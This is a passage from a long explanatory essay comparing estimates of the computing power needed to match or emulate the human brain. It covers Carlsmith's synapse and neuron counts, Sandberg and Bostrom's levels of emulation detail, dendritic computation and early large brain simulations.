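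These estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, often a thousand times a second. The firing rate then no longer affects the estimate. At that update rate, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith accepts that his estimate depends heavily on his choice to count spikes. That choice seems reasonable because a program has nothing to calculate at a silent synapse whose weight isn't changing, and at least one large brain simulation has worked this way, updating neurons at fixed intervals and synapses only when spikes arrived.

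The same choice determines whether a lower firing rate reduces Bostrom's figure. In a note, Bostrom linked his 100 spikes a second to time steps of a hundredth of a second. A program that updated every synapse at each step would still need his 2.5×10^17 operations a second, however rarely the neurons fired. He thought steps of a thousandth of a second would be fine enough for nearly everything, with the exception of locating sounds by comparing the two ears. Those shorter steps would raise the total tenfold in an unoptimised simulation, but he left the estimate alone because his other inputs seemed too high. Hearing does involve some of the most precise timing in any brain, and certain neurons in owls respond to timing differences of less than ten millionths of a second. If much of the human brain needed such precision, every figure in this section would be too low.

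### Deciding when to fire

Deciding when neurons fire may take roughly as much computing power as processing the spikes that reach their synapses. The brain has thousands of synapses for each neuron, but a synapse receives a spike perhaps once a second, while a program may have to check a thousand times a second whether each neuron should fire.

Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed for three models of a neuron. The simplest is a unit common in artificial neural networks, which outputs zero if its total input is negative and passes the total on if it is positive. At one operation every hundredth of a second, 10^11 such units need 10^13 FLOP/s. Eugene Izhikevich's model has two equations and takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. It reproduces behavior of real neurons that cruder spiking models miss, such as firing more slowly during a steady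 input. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. It takes 120 FLOP per neuron for every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith uses 10^17 as his high figure but suspects it is more than is needed, partly because simpler models have predicted real spikes fairly well. One model predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, and 82% of the spikes of another type of cell. He also cites a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and their relatives. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. A model of the circuit evidently doesn't have to copy every property of its cells exactly.

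This evidence has limits. Eve Marder, an expert on the crustacean circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to reproduce the circuit's smooth changes between modes of operation. Simple models may also have succeeded first in the parts of nervous systems that are easiest to model. In many single-neuron tests, experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, which skips whatever the dendrites would have done to the inputs.

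### Learning

A machine that matches the brain also has to learn. In the classic Hebbian rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons on either side. Carlsmith estimates that each update takes roughly 3 to 5 FLOP. The standard method for training artificial networks works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to an error. This takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, so it roughly doubles the total. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more elaborate synapse, with several variables that change at different speeds so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith guesses that it would multiply the computation required by 2 to 30.

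Some of the changes are too slow to add much to the total. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines on their dendrites where synapses form. Even if each change took an enormous calculation, these changes would add little to the computation needed for 10^14 synaptic events a second. Carlsmith estimates that learning takes from less than one FLOP to 100 FLOP per event, and at most 10^17 FLOP/s in total. Several experts found this plausible, but Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might also tune its ion channels, which are much more numerous than its synapses. In that case, the computation needed for learning would depend little on the number of synaptic events.

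The three parts add up to at most 3×10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith rounds the total to a range of 10^13 to 10^17. He says he began with one FLOP per synaptic event and noticed that another factor of 10 to 100 would cover many of the complications he had come across, so the close match between the parts isn't independent confirmation. His best guess for a model of this type is about 10^15, in the middle of the range.

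### What dendrites compute

The most disputed question is how much a neuron does with its inputs before they reach the cell body. Inputs that arrive close together on a dendritic branch can have an effect quite different from the sum of their separate effects, and dendrites also have voltage-sensitive channels that can produce local spikes. The simplest models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires. *Local processors*, a review of research on active dendrites, describes a pyramidal cell as having two regions, a tall "apical" tree and several short "basal" branches, which receive different inputs and combine them differently.

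In a well-known 2020 study, Albert Gidon and colleagues found that dendrites in human cortical neurons can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", and a single standard artificial neuron cannot compute it. According to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), the channels involved respond only within a narrow range of voltages, so one input can set off a dendritic spike, but two at once may push the voltage too far and block it.

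It is harder to show that brains depend on such abilities. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. Spikes use scarce energy, so he takes this as a sign that the dendritic spikes matter for something. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) counts as established the division into apical tree, basal branches and cell body, along with long-lasting voltage changes in the apical tree. The idea that this voltage encodes particular details of a task is only plausible, because nobody has yet confirmed it with recordings from an apical tree in a living animal.

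Estimates of how much computation dendrites require vary widely. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to cover interactions in dendrites, and estimated that a simulation detailed enough to preserve a personality would need 10^19 calculations a second. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of a dendrite limits the computation needed. Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites makes 1,000 additions and then applies one non-linear function, for which he allows 10 FLOP, so it needs 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each of which adds up 100 of them and applies its own non-linear function before passing the result on, the total rises to only 1,120 FLOP. Because a dendrite is a tree, it can't have more of these branches than it has inputs, so the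 model with dendrites needs at most about eleven times as many FLOP as the one without.

Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument. It compares dendrites with a model that processes every input at every time step, while his own estimate counts only the inputs that receive a spike. If a neuron has 1,000 synapses and each receives one spike a second, about one spike arrives every millisecond, and processing it takes one FLOP. Recalculating 100 dendritic branches in the same millisecond would take 1,000 FLOP. For the whole brain, the branches would need 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. With 1,000 branches per neuron, they would need 10^18 FLOP/s.

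Many published models need far fewer branches. Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues showed in 2003 that a two-layer network, with one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body, explained 94% of the variation in a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. In that case, treating dendrites as wires caused a modest error, and correcting it took little extra computation.

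### One neuron as a deep network

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London got a very different result in a 2020 preprint that Carlsmith discusses. They fed random spikes into the 1,278 simulated synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. Then they trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell would fire. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and distinguished moments with a spike from those without one almost perfectly.

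Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let in more current when the voltage around them has already risen, so neighbouring inputs can reinforce one another. After the researchers removed this effect from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the network needs from its size, and Beniaguev told him the answer looked about right. The first layer combines the 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps for each of 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers take 3.4 million. Each multiplication is paired with an addition, so the network needs nearly 2×10^7 FLOP for a millisecond of activity, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2×10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Skipping inputs that receive no spike would save at most the first layer's share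 of the computation, about 60%.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, every 10 milliseconds | 10^2 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 10^4 | 10^15 |
| 100 dendritic branches, every millisecond | 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, without dendrites | 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 |
| The detailed model that the network imitates | 10^13 (very rough) | 10^24 |

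If brains need this much computing per neuron, Carlsmith's central estimate is about a million times too low. He doesn't treat the study as strong evidence for that. Beniaguev and colleagues say a much smaller network might do the same job, so theirs shows only how much computing is enough. They also had their network predict individual spikes very precisely, which is more precision than the brain needs if it relies mostly on average firing rates. The network imitated a simulated neuron rather than a living cell, so it may reproduce details that don't matter and lack some that do.

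Carlsmith's other objection is that predicting a system can be much harder than doing the system's useful work. For example, forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though the hurricane couldn't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by training a real pyramidal neuron on a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high figure, but Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

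Later research suggests that human neurons may be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes the same kind of test on models of human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. With 128 units per layer, networks of every depth predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. The likely reasons are the human cell's larger and more complex dendrites and the stronger effect of its NMDA receptors. According to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, human pyramidal cells in these layers average 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents.

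These differences don't settle how much computing power a model of a human cell would need, because lower accuracy at a given network size doesn't show how much larger the network would have to be. If the number of branches rises in proportion to the length of dendrite, a branch-by-branch model would need only about twice as much computing power for a human cell as for a rodent one. Part of the extra complexity may also serve to connect cells, and a count of synapses already includes those connections. *Of mice and men*, which compares computer reconstructions of human and mouse cortex, found that human pyramidal cells form more complex networks even though they are more thinly spread, and attributes this to denser branching near the cell body.

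How seriously experts take the high figure of 2×10^21 depends partly on where they start. Carlsmith noticed that some start with simple models that have worked and ask for proof that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full biology and ask for proof that a model can leave any of it out. Neither side can yet provide the proof the other wants. The successes of simple models make the figure look much too high for matching what the brain can do, but they come from a few favourable cases, and nobody has a complete working model of even a simple animal's nervous system to check them against.

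### Glia, gap junctions and slow chemicals

The formula counts only spikes that arrive at chemical synapses, but brain cells also influence one another in several other ways. About half the cells in the brain are not neurons, and most of these are glia. Star-shaped glia called astrocytes wrap around synapses, detect single synaptic events, and release chemicals that affect neurons. In zebrafish, they accumulate evidence that the animal's actions aren't working, then make it change its behaviour. Neurons are also connected by gap junctions, direct electrical contacts that pass signals in both directions in a fraction of a millisecond. Neuropeptides and other chemicals that reach many cells at once can change how whole circuits respond.

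Carlsmith's best guess is that these signals wouldn't add much to a total that already allows up to 10^17 FLOP/s for spikes and learning, though he doesn't dispute that they matter.

The brain has about one glial cell per neuron, not ten as was once claimed, so including glia would at most double the estimate if each took as much computing as a neuron. A non-neuronal cell also uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be strange if glia did most of the brain's computing. But astrocytes, a type of glial cell, may each have more connections than a neuron, so counting an astrocyte as one neuron could underestimate the computing it needs.

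Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, act on groups of cells, and can take seconds or minutes to have their effect. By one estimate, a nerve ending needs about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. A program could presumably update such signals rarely and for many cells at once. Marder objects that slow and fast processes in the nervous system constantly interact, and that neuroscientists separate them partly because their experiments and models require it. If a program had to update every slow chemical variable as often as the fast ones, it would save no computation.

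Gap junctions are the hardest case for Carlsmith because they are faster than chemical synapses and equally precise. A model may have to update them at every time step, perhaps a thousand times as often as spikes arrive at a chemical synapse. By his own account, he sets them aside mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor. A rough calculation also gives him some support. If the brain has one gap junction for every hundred synapses, or 10^12 to 10^13 in all, then updating each one a thousand times a second at one FLOP per update would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. That would raise his lower estimates a lot but stay within his range. The total would be much higher if gap junctions needed elaborate calculations. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm's nervous system, thought they could help produce nearly chaotic behaviour that takes a lot of computing power to model.

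### The same method applied to a computer chip

Counting parts can also give far too high an estimate. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the method to a V100, an Nvidia chip with about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Without knowing how the chip works, that person might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because each arithmetic operation uses many transistors.

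Neurons may work together in groups, which would fit Bostrom's argument that brains are redundant. Recordings show that the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Carlsmith says that with more time, he would first have investigated whether groups of neurons could be modelled instead of single cells. Overall, he finds the reasons to go below his range stronger than the reasons to go above it.

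The chip doesn't show how large the correction for a brain should be, since no part of the brain corresponds neatly to a transistor. The method would also give too low a figure if the simple models left out something the brain's abilities depend on.

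## Simulating the brain at finer and finer levels of detail

Carlsmith could ignore most of what happens inside a neuron because he was asking only how much computing power would match the brain's performance. Anyone who wants to copy a particular brain has less freedom to leave things out, since nobody knows in advance which parts of its biology make it behave as it does. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a two-day workshop on what such a copy would require. The participants worked on neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology, and included Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had both published estimates of the brain's computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom based their 2008 roadmap on these discussions and an earlier paper. The roadmap describes eleven levels of detail at which software could model a brain, and gives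 the computing power needed for eight of them.

### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish simulation from emulation by treating the brain as a system whose state changes from moment to moment according to a rule. A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but emulates it only if the program's rule also matches the brain's, apart from how it labels the states. They also define different levels of success for emulation. A "species generic" emulation would behave and learn as humans in general do, while an "individual" one would resemble the scanned person more than anyone else and keep most of that person's memories and skills.

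The plan is to slice and scan a preserved brain, list its parts and connections, and give the computer a rule for how each part responds to its neighbours. If the list and the rules are right, the simulation will behave like the brain, even if nobody knows what a given piece of cortex is for. For example, if brains use synchronised rhythms to bind separate ideas together, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if its programmers don't know about them.

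According to Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating the brain at finer levels generally requires less understanding but far more computing power. Moravec could replace the retina with a short program because people knew roughly what the retina does. A programmer who doesn't know what a circuit does has to simulate everything in it that might matter. Sandberg and Bostrom think the earliest emulations may need a finer level than later ones, because nobody will yet have tested what a program can safely leave out. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to what a mature emulation would need.

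The plan also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation: events on a small scale affect larger ones only through a few summary quantities. Computers have this property, which is why an emulator of an old console can ignore the transistors' voltages. But in a turbulent fluid, small eddies alter large ones, and a model that leaves them out gives wrong results. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the brain might have a separation at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. They accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such separation at any scale. As a reason for caution, they cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. This shows that small disturbances can spread, but even a fairly coarse model represents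 when each neuron fires.

### Eight estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted the hierarchy of levels from one proposed by John Fiala, one of the participants. They give no computing figure for three of the levels: the two coarsest, which treat the brain as a set of functional modules or connected regions, and the finest, which follows quantum interactions. The table shows the other eight. A compartment is a small piece of a neuron that the software treats as having a single voltage, and a metabolite is a small molecule that takes part in the cell's chemistry.

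| Level | Items to update | FLOP per item per step | Steps a second | FLOP/s as printed | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolites | 10^18 (100 in each of 10^16 compartments) | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
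| Proteins | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3×10^14 |

A population model records only the average activity of groups of about a thousand neurons. Updating its 10^13 connections a hundred times a second, at one operation each, takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Moravec, who also assumed that programs could replace groups of a thousand neurons, gave an estimate a tenth as large.

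From metabolites down to single molecules, each item takes 1,000 operations per step, so the total depends on the number of items and the number of steps per second. A model of metabolites has 10^18 items and takes 10^4 steps per second, so it needs 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^25 operations per second. Tracking a thousand proteins and metabolites in each compartment instead of a hundred metabolites raises this to 10^26, and allowing ten states for each raises it to 10^27. A model that also tracks where the complexes are in the cell has 10^21 items and takes a million steps per second, which brings the total to 10^30. A model of single molecules has 10^25 items and takes 10^15 steps per second, which brings it to 10^43. At that level, the two largest AI data centres together, at 2×10^21 FLOP/s, would take about 160 trillion years to simulate one second of thought.

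Most people who cite the roadmap quote a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. As AI Impacts explains, these are the totals for spiking networks, electrophysiology and metabolites, the levels the workshop's participants thought most plausible. The evidence for their view is an informal poll. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suggested that at least the first emulations might need some details of protein complexes. Fiala thought capturing an individual required at least a spiking network, and capturing everything that neurons compute probably required metabolites or something finer. Others thought an individual brain required at least electrophysiology.

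The roadmap's acknowledgements name thirteen participants, some of them philosophers or economists. The range therefore reflects what a small invited group believed in 2007 and is not a statistical margin of error.

### The figure for spiking networks

Sandberg and Bostrom print a total of 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking network, but the numbers beside it (10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10^19. A total of 10^18 would require 10^14 connections, which is also within the accepted range for the brain's synapses. This factor of ten is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it determines whether a present machine, LineShine, is fast enough at 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s.

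Skipping silent synapses, as Carlsmith's count does, saves much more. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula from a 2007 review by Romain Brette and colleagues, for programs that update each neuron at every time step but process a synapse only when a spike arrives:

(neurons × steps per second × operations per update) + (neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per spike)

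Their example assumes 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike a second and time steps of a tenth of a millisecond. With 10^11 neurons, the simulation must handle 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 synaptic events every second. If each takes 10 operations, the total is 2×10^16 FLOP/s, which is 500 times less than the spiking-network estimate of 10^19 and within Carlsmith's range. Most of the computing in the spiking-network estimate therefore goes into synapses that are not receiving spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that gap junctions or direct interactions between dendrites would make such a simulation much more demanding.

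### What the cheaper neuron models leave out

The choice of neuron model also affects the total. In 2004 Eugene Izhikevich compared eleven models by the number of operations they need and by how many features of real neurons they reproduce, such as particular firing patterns. Sandberg and Bostrom use his figures. The table shows six of the models, with the last column scaled to 10^11 neurons.

| Model | Features reproduced | FLOP per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for the brain |
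|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 3 | 5 | 5×10^14 |
| Izhikevich | 21 | 13 | 1.3×10^15 |
| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 11 | 72 | 7×10^15 |
| Hindmarsh-Rose | 18 | 120 | 1.2×10^16 |
| Morris-Lecar | 14 | 600 | 6×10^16 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 19 | 1,200 | 1.2×10^17 |

An integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the sum is large enough. Izhikevich's model reproduces seven times as many features with less than three times the computation. It also reproduces more features than the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which needs about 90 times as many operations as his. Izhikevich achieved this saving by analyzing the Hodgkin-Huxley equations mathematically and keeping only what determines the pattern of firing. Understanding a system can therefore reduce the computing needed to simulate it.

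Of the eleven models, only Morris-Lecar and Hodgkin-Huxley are meant to represent what happens in the cell's membrane. The others imitate the resulting spikes, which may be enough while conditions stay the same. But a model without ion channels can't directly show what happens when a drug or hormone alters those channels. Someone has to work out the effect separately and adjust the model to match.

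All the figures in the table are for a current entering the cell body. They leave out the dendrites, the synapses and the chemistry of learning. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that including the dendrites in full would multiply the computation by 1,000 to 10,000. They say that an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably be severely confused and unable to form long-term memories. Models of learning range from a single number per synapse to networks of more than 30 substances. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a single number is very likely too simple and that a handful would cover most of what experimenters observe.

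In *Cellular computation and cognition*, Fitch makes a broader criticism of standard neural network models. He argues that each neuron is itself a complex computing system, which stores information in the shape of its dendrites and in chemical marks on its genes as well as in its synapses. If he is right, an emulation needs more memory than a list of synaptic strengths would take, but it may not need much more computing. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, gene expression changes over minutes to hours, so a program could update it rarely.

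### Ten thousand compartments per neuron

An electrophysiological model divides each neuron into compartments and calculates the currents flowing through each one. Modellers try to make compartments small enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% from one to the next. On a plain stretch of fibre, 100 to 200 micrometres may be short enough, but where a neuron branches heavily they need compartments of about 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide and allow 10,000 compartments for each of 10^11 neurons, or 10^15 in all.

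This is probably generous for the average neuron. A typical human pyramidal cell in the upper cortex has 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, which makes only about 1,200 pieces of 10 micrometres each. Axon branches would add more, but most neurons are granule cells, which are much smaller.

The printed total of 10^22 FLOP/s also seems to count the time steps twice. Sandberg and Bostrom give the cost as 10^3 operations per millisecond for each compartment, close to the 1,200 of the Hodgkin-Huxley model. At 10^4 steps a second, a millisecond already contains ten steps. The total should therefore be the cost per millisecond times the 1,000 milliseconds in a second:

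10^15 compartments × 10^3 operations × 10^3 milliseconds = 10^21 FLOP/s

The roadmap also gives a very different figure for the same kind of model, at the end of a list of earlier estimates of the brain's capacity. This estimate is 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s, assuming 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations at 1,200 operations per compartment. It appears to count the operations needed to simulate one millisecond as if they covered a full second. Correcting for that multiplies the figure by 1,000, to 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s. The memory figure printed next to it, 10^28 bits, is wrong by much more, since fourteen bytes in each of 10^15 compartments is about 10^17 bits.

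With these corrections, the roadmap's two estimates for a detailed electrical model are both about 10^21 FLOP/s, instead of differing by almost four orders of magnitude. The agreement doesn't independently support the figure, because both estimates use the same number of compartments and nearly the same amount of computation per compartment.

Models with fewer compartments need far less computing power. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field that keeps the roadmap's definition of emulation, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. This range covers models that treat the neuron as a single point and models that divide it into five compartments. If each human neuron took the same amount, a human brain would need 3×10^16 to 4×10^17 FLOP/s. The five-compartment model uses nearly as much computing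 per compartment as the roadmap does, so almost all of the gap between 4×10^17 and 10^21 FLOP/s comes from using five compartments instead of 10,000.

The number of compartments a model needs depends on what dendrites do. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review by Andreas Herz and colleagues, who thought that models with a few compartments could perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, except possibly some of the non-linear processing in dendrites.

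### Adding the chemistry

Adding metabolites raises the listed total a thousandfold, to 10^25 FLOP/s. A factor of 10 comes from raising the number of compartments from 10^15 to 10^16, a change that is not explained alongside the figures. The remaining factor of 100 comes from tracking 100 substances in each compartment, each requiring as many operations per step as a whole compartment did in the electrical model.

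The model in this estimate also updates every substance 10,000 times a second. Ion channels can open in a tenth of a millisecond, so that rate suits voltages, but much of the brain's chemistry is slower. If a program updated the metabolites ten times a second, the same model would need 10^18 × 10^3 × 10 = 10^22 FLOP/s. The programmers would have to know which substances they could update less often, because chemical processes in neurons take from less than a millisecond to weeks, according to Sandberg and Bostrom.

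A simulation might also need to track more detail than the concentration of each chemical. The spines on which synapses form are so small that one may contain only a few molecules of a given substance. Chance then affects the reactions, and a chemical switch that would be stable in a larger volume can flip by itself. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that this noise matters but suggest that a program might only need to reproduce its statistics, which would take far less computing than following each molecule.

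Glial cells might have to be simulated in the same way as neurons, which Sandberg and Bostrom expect would raise the memory needed at least tenfold. With the lower modern count of glia, the increase would be smaller. The simulation might also have to include the weak electric fields that spread between neighbouring cells. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that a grid fine enough to represent these fields would take up about 10 terabytes, and they expect it to need about as much processing as a detailed compartment model.

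An emulated person would also need a robot body or a simulated body and surroundings. One estimate is that simulating a realistic body would take about 10^14 FLOP/s and a convincing environment several times that. This would add very little to a brain model running at 10^18 FLOP/s, but a noticeable amount to a population model running at 10^15.

### Memory

Memory requirements rise less steeply than computing requirements when moving from a spiking network to an electrophysiological model. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes for each of the spiking network's 10^15 connections, including four to record which neurons it joins, for a total of 8,000 terabytes. For the electrophysiological model, they allow one byte for each of ten quantities in each electrical compartment, for a total of 10,000 terabytes.

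They expected processing speed to be a more serious problem than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between processors are now the main limits on simulating mammalian brains. A single modern chip is fast enough for their mouse model, but the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the chip holds 288 gigabytes.

The two views are compatible because they concern different levels of detail. A spiking network would need 8,000 terabytes of memory, which would fill about 28,000 AMD MI355X chips. At 64-bit precision, those chips would perform 2×10^18 FLOP/s, about a hundred times what the network needs if the simulation ignores silent synapses. Enough chips to hold a model with 10^15 electrical compartments would be several hundred times too slow to run it at 64-bit precision, and about six times too slow even at 8-bit.

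### Proteins and microtubules as processors

Some much higher estimates treat molecules as the brain's basic processors. Thagard argued in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) that almost all computer models of the mind wrongly ignore the brain's chemistry. Hormones and other chemical messengers change how neurons fire, sometimes for hours or days. Drugs that act on these messengers alter people's moods, and moods affect how people remember, judge and solve problems. He therefore thought that Kurzweil's estimate, which counts only neurons and their synapses, was far too low.

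Thagard suggested 10^23 calculations a second. He counted every protein molecule as a small processor, with a billion in each of 100 billion neurons, and supposed that one neuron might influence a million others through hormones. He gave the number of proteins as 10^17, but a billion times 100 billion is 10^20, so his assumptions lead to 10^26. Neither figure is a speed, because the calculation doesn't include how often a protein or a hormone acts.

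Even with a rate added, the number of proteins would be a poor measure of computing. A cell's proteins work together, as a chip's transistors do, and many of them do jobs such as keeping the cell alive. Simulating hormones may also take less computing than Thagard's factor of a million implies, since a program can update them for many cells at once.

Thagard acknowledged that counting each protein as a processor might not be legitimate, and he did not think models of the mind had to be molecular. His evidence is a good reason to include chemical messengers in an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that modelling them is probably crucial.

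The highest figure on AI Impacts' list, 10^28 FLOP/s, comes from the physicist Jack Tuszynski. It is based on microtubules, thin protein tubes that help a cell keep its shape and transport material within it. In 2006 Tuszynski treated the states of a microtubule's building blocks as stored information that could change in a nanosecond. Sandberg and Bostrom report his result as 10^19 bytes for the whole brain. Multiplying that by a billion changes a second gives 10^28.

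They object that a large brain would seem unnecessary if each cell did so much computing. Neurons use a lot of energy, and on Tuszynski's figures an animal with a millionth as many neurons would still have 10^22 FLOP/s. The estimate also assumes that microtubules process information at all. A structure that can change state a billion times a second doesn't necessarily do so, and its changes affect behaviour only if they alter the signals the neuron sends.

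A few theorists have proposed that microtubules are quantum computers. If each of the brain's roughly 10^16 microtubules held one quantum bit and all of them worked together, an ordinary computer would need 2 to the power of 10^16 bits to emulate them, which is physically impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom consider quantum computation in microtubules very unlikely to matter. By one calculation they cite, quantum states in neurons would break down within 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons normally act. Supporters reply that some mechanism may protect these states for longer, but Sandberg and Bostrom knew of no evidence that the brain uses such states.

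### How to find out which level is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest modelling the same small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail and comparing the results. Researchers would start with the most detailed model they can build, then remove detail until its behaviour changes noticeably. This shows only how much detail a simpler model needs to imitate the detailed one, so researchers would also have to check the detailed model against living tissue. The retina is a promising place to start, partly because it is easy to reach.

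Researchers could also test an emulation's memory by training an animal, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. A generic model of the species would not have the learned response, so success would be good evidence that the scan and the model had captured what made that brain different from others.

Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary level of detail as a central, unresolved question. They want to settle it in the roundworm *C. elegans*, young zebrafish and fruit flies by collecting data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same individual animals. Experimenters would also need to switch chosen neurons on or off, for example with light, and check whether the model predicts how the others respond, because models with very different settings can reproduce the same recording of normal activity. As of 2025, nobody had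 recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons.

A success in these experiments would be easier to interpret than a failure. If a spiking model of a fly's brain predicted the effects of interventions its builders had not used to tune it, those predictions would not require finer detail. If it failed, the model might be too coarse, or its builders might have the wrong synaptic strengths. They could tell which by adding one kind of detail at a time and testing each version on new interventions. If active dendrites improved the predictions, an emulation would need more computing than the 2×10^16 FLOP/s of a simple spiking network, and the experiments would show how many compartments were worth including. If adding metabolites then made no further difference,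 there would be little reason to keep 10^25 FLOP/s in the range. Researchers would need to confirm either result in mammals.

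## What brain simulations have needed in practice

The figures so far come from counting the brain's parts and multiplying. Researchers have also run large brain simulations, which give another kind of figure. Multiplying a computer's maximum speed by the time it takes to simulate one second of brain activity gives the number of operations it could have done in that time. It actually did fewer, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. But running the same model in real time, with the same software and no gain in efficiency, would need a machine capable of at least that many operations per second.

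### Two early runs

In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran a model of the cortex on one of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers. It had 22 million neurons with six compartments each, and 11 billion synapses. The machine had a nominal capacity of 11.5×10^12 FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds, or about an hour and 40 minutes, to simulate one second:

11.5×10^12 × 5,942 = 7×10^16 FLOP per simulated second

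A human brain has about 4,500 times as many neurons as the model, so scaling by neurons gives 3×10^20 FLOP/s. Scaling to the brain's 10^15 synapses gives 6×10^21 FLOP/s. The second figure is twenty times higher because the model had only 500 synapses per neuron, while a brain with 10^15 synapses and 10^11 neurons has 10,000 per neuron. Both figures come from simple multiplication and assume that a much larger machine would run just as efficiently. Djurfeldt's group did not publish either estimate.

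The equations inside the neurons account for very little of this. Using Izhikevich's figure for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment, the 132 million compartments would need 1.6×10^14 FLOP per simulated second, about 0.2% of what the machine could have done. The synapses took up some of the rest, and some went unused.

Izhikevich had run a much larger network of much simpler neurons in 2005. It had 10^11 of them, and his 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second. If each processor ran at 3 billion cycles a second, the total is:

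27 × 3×10^9 × 4.3×10^6 seconds = 3.5×10^17 cycles

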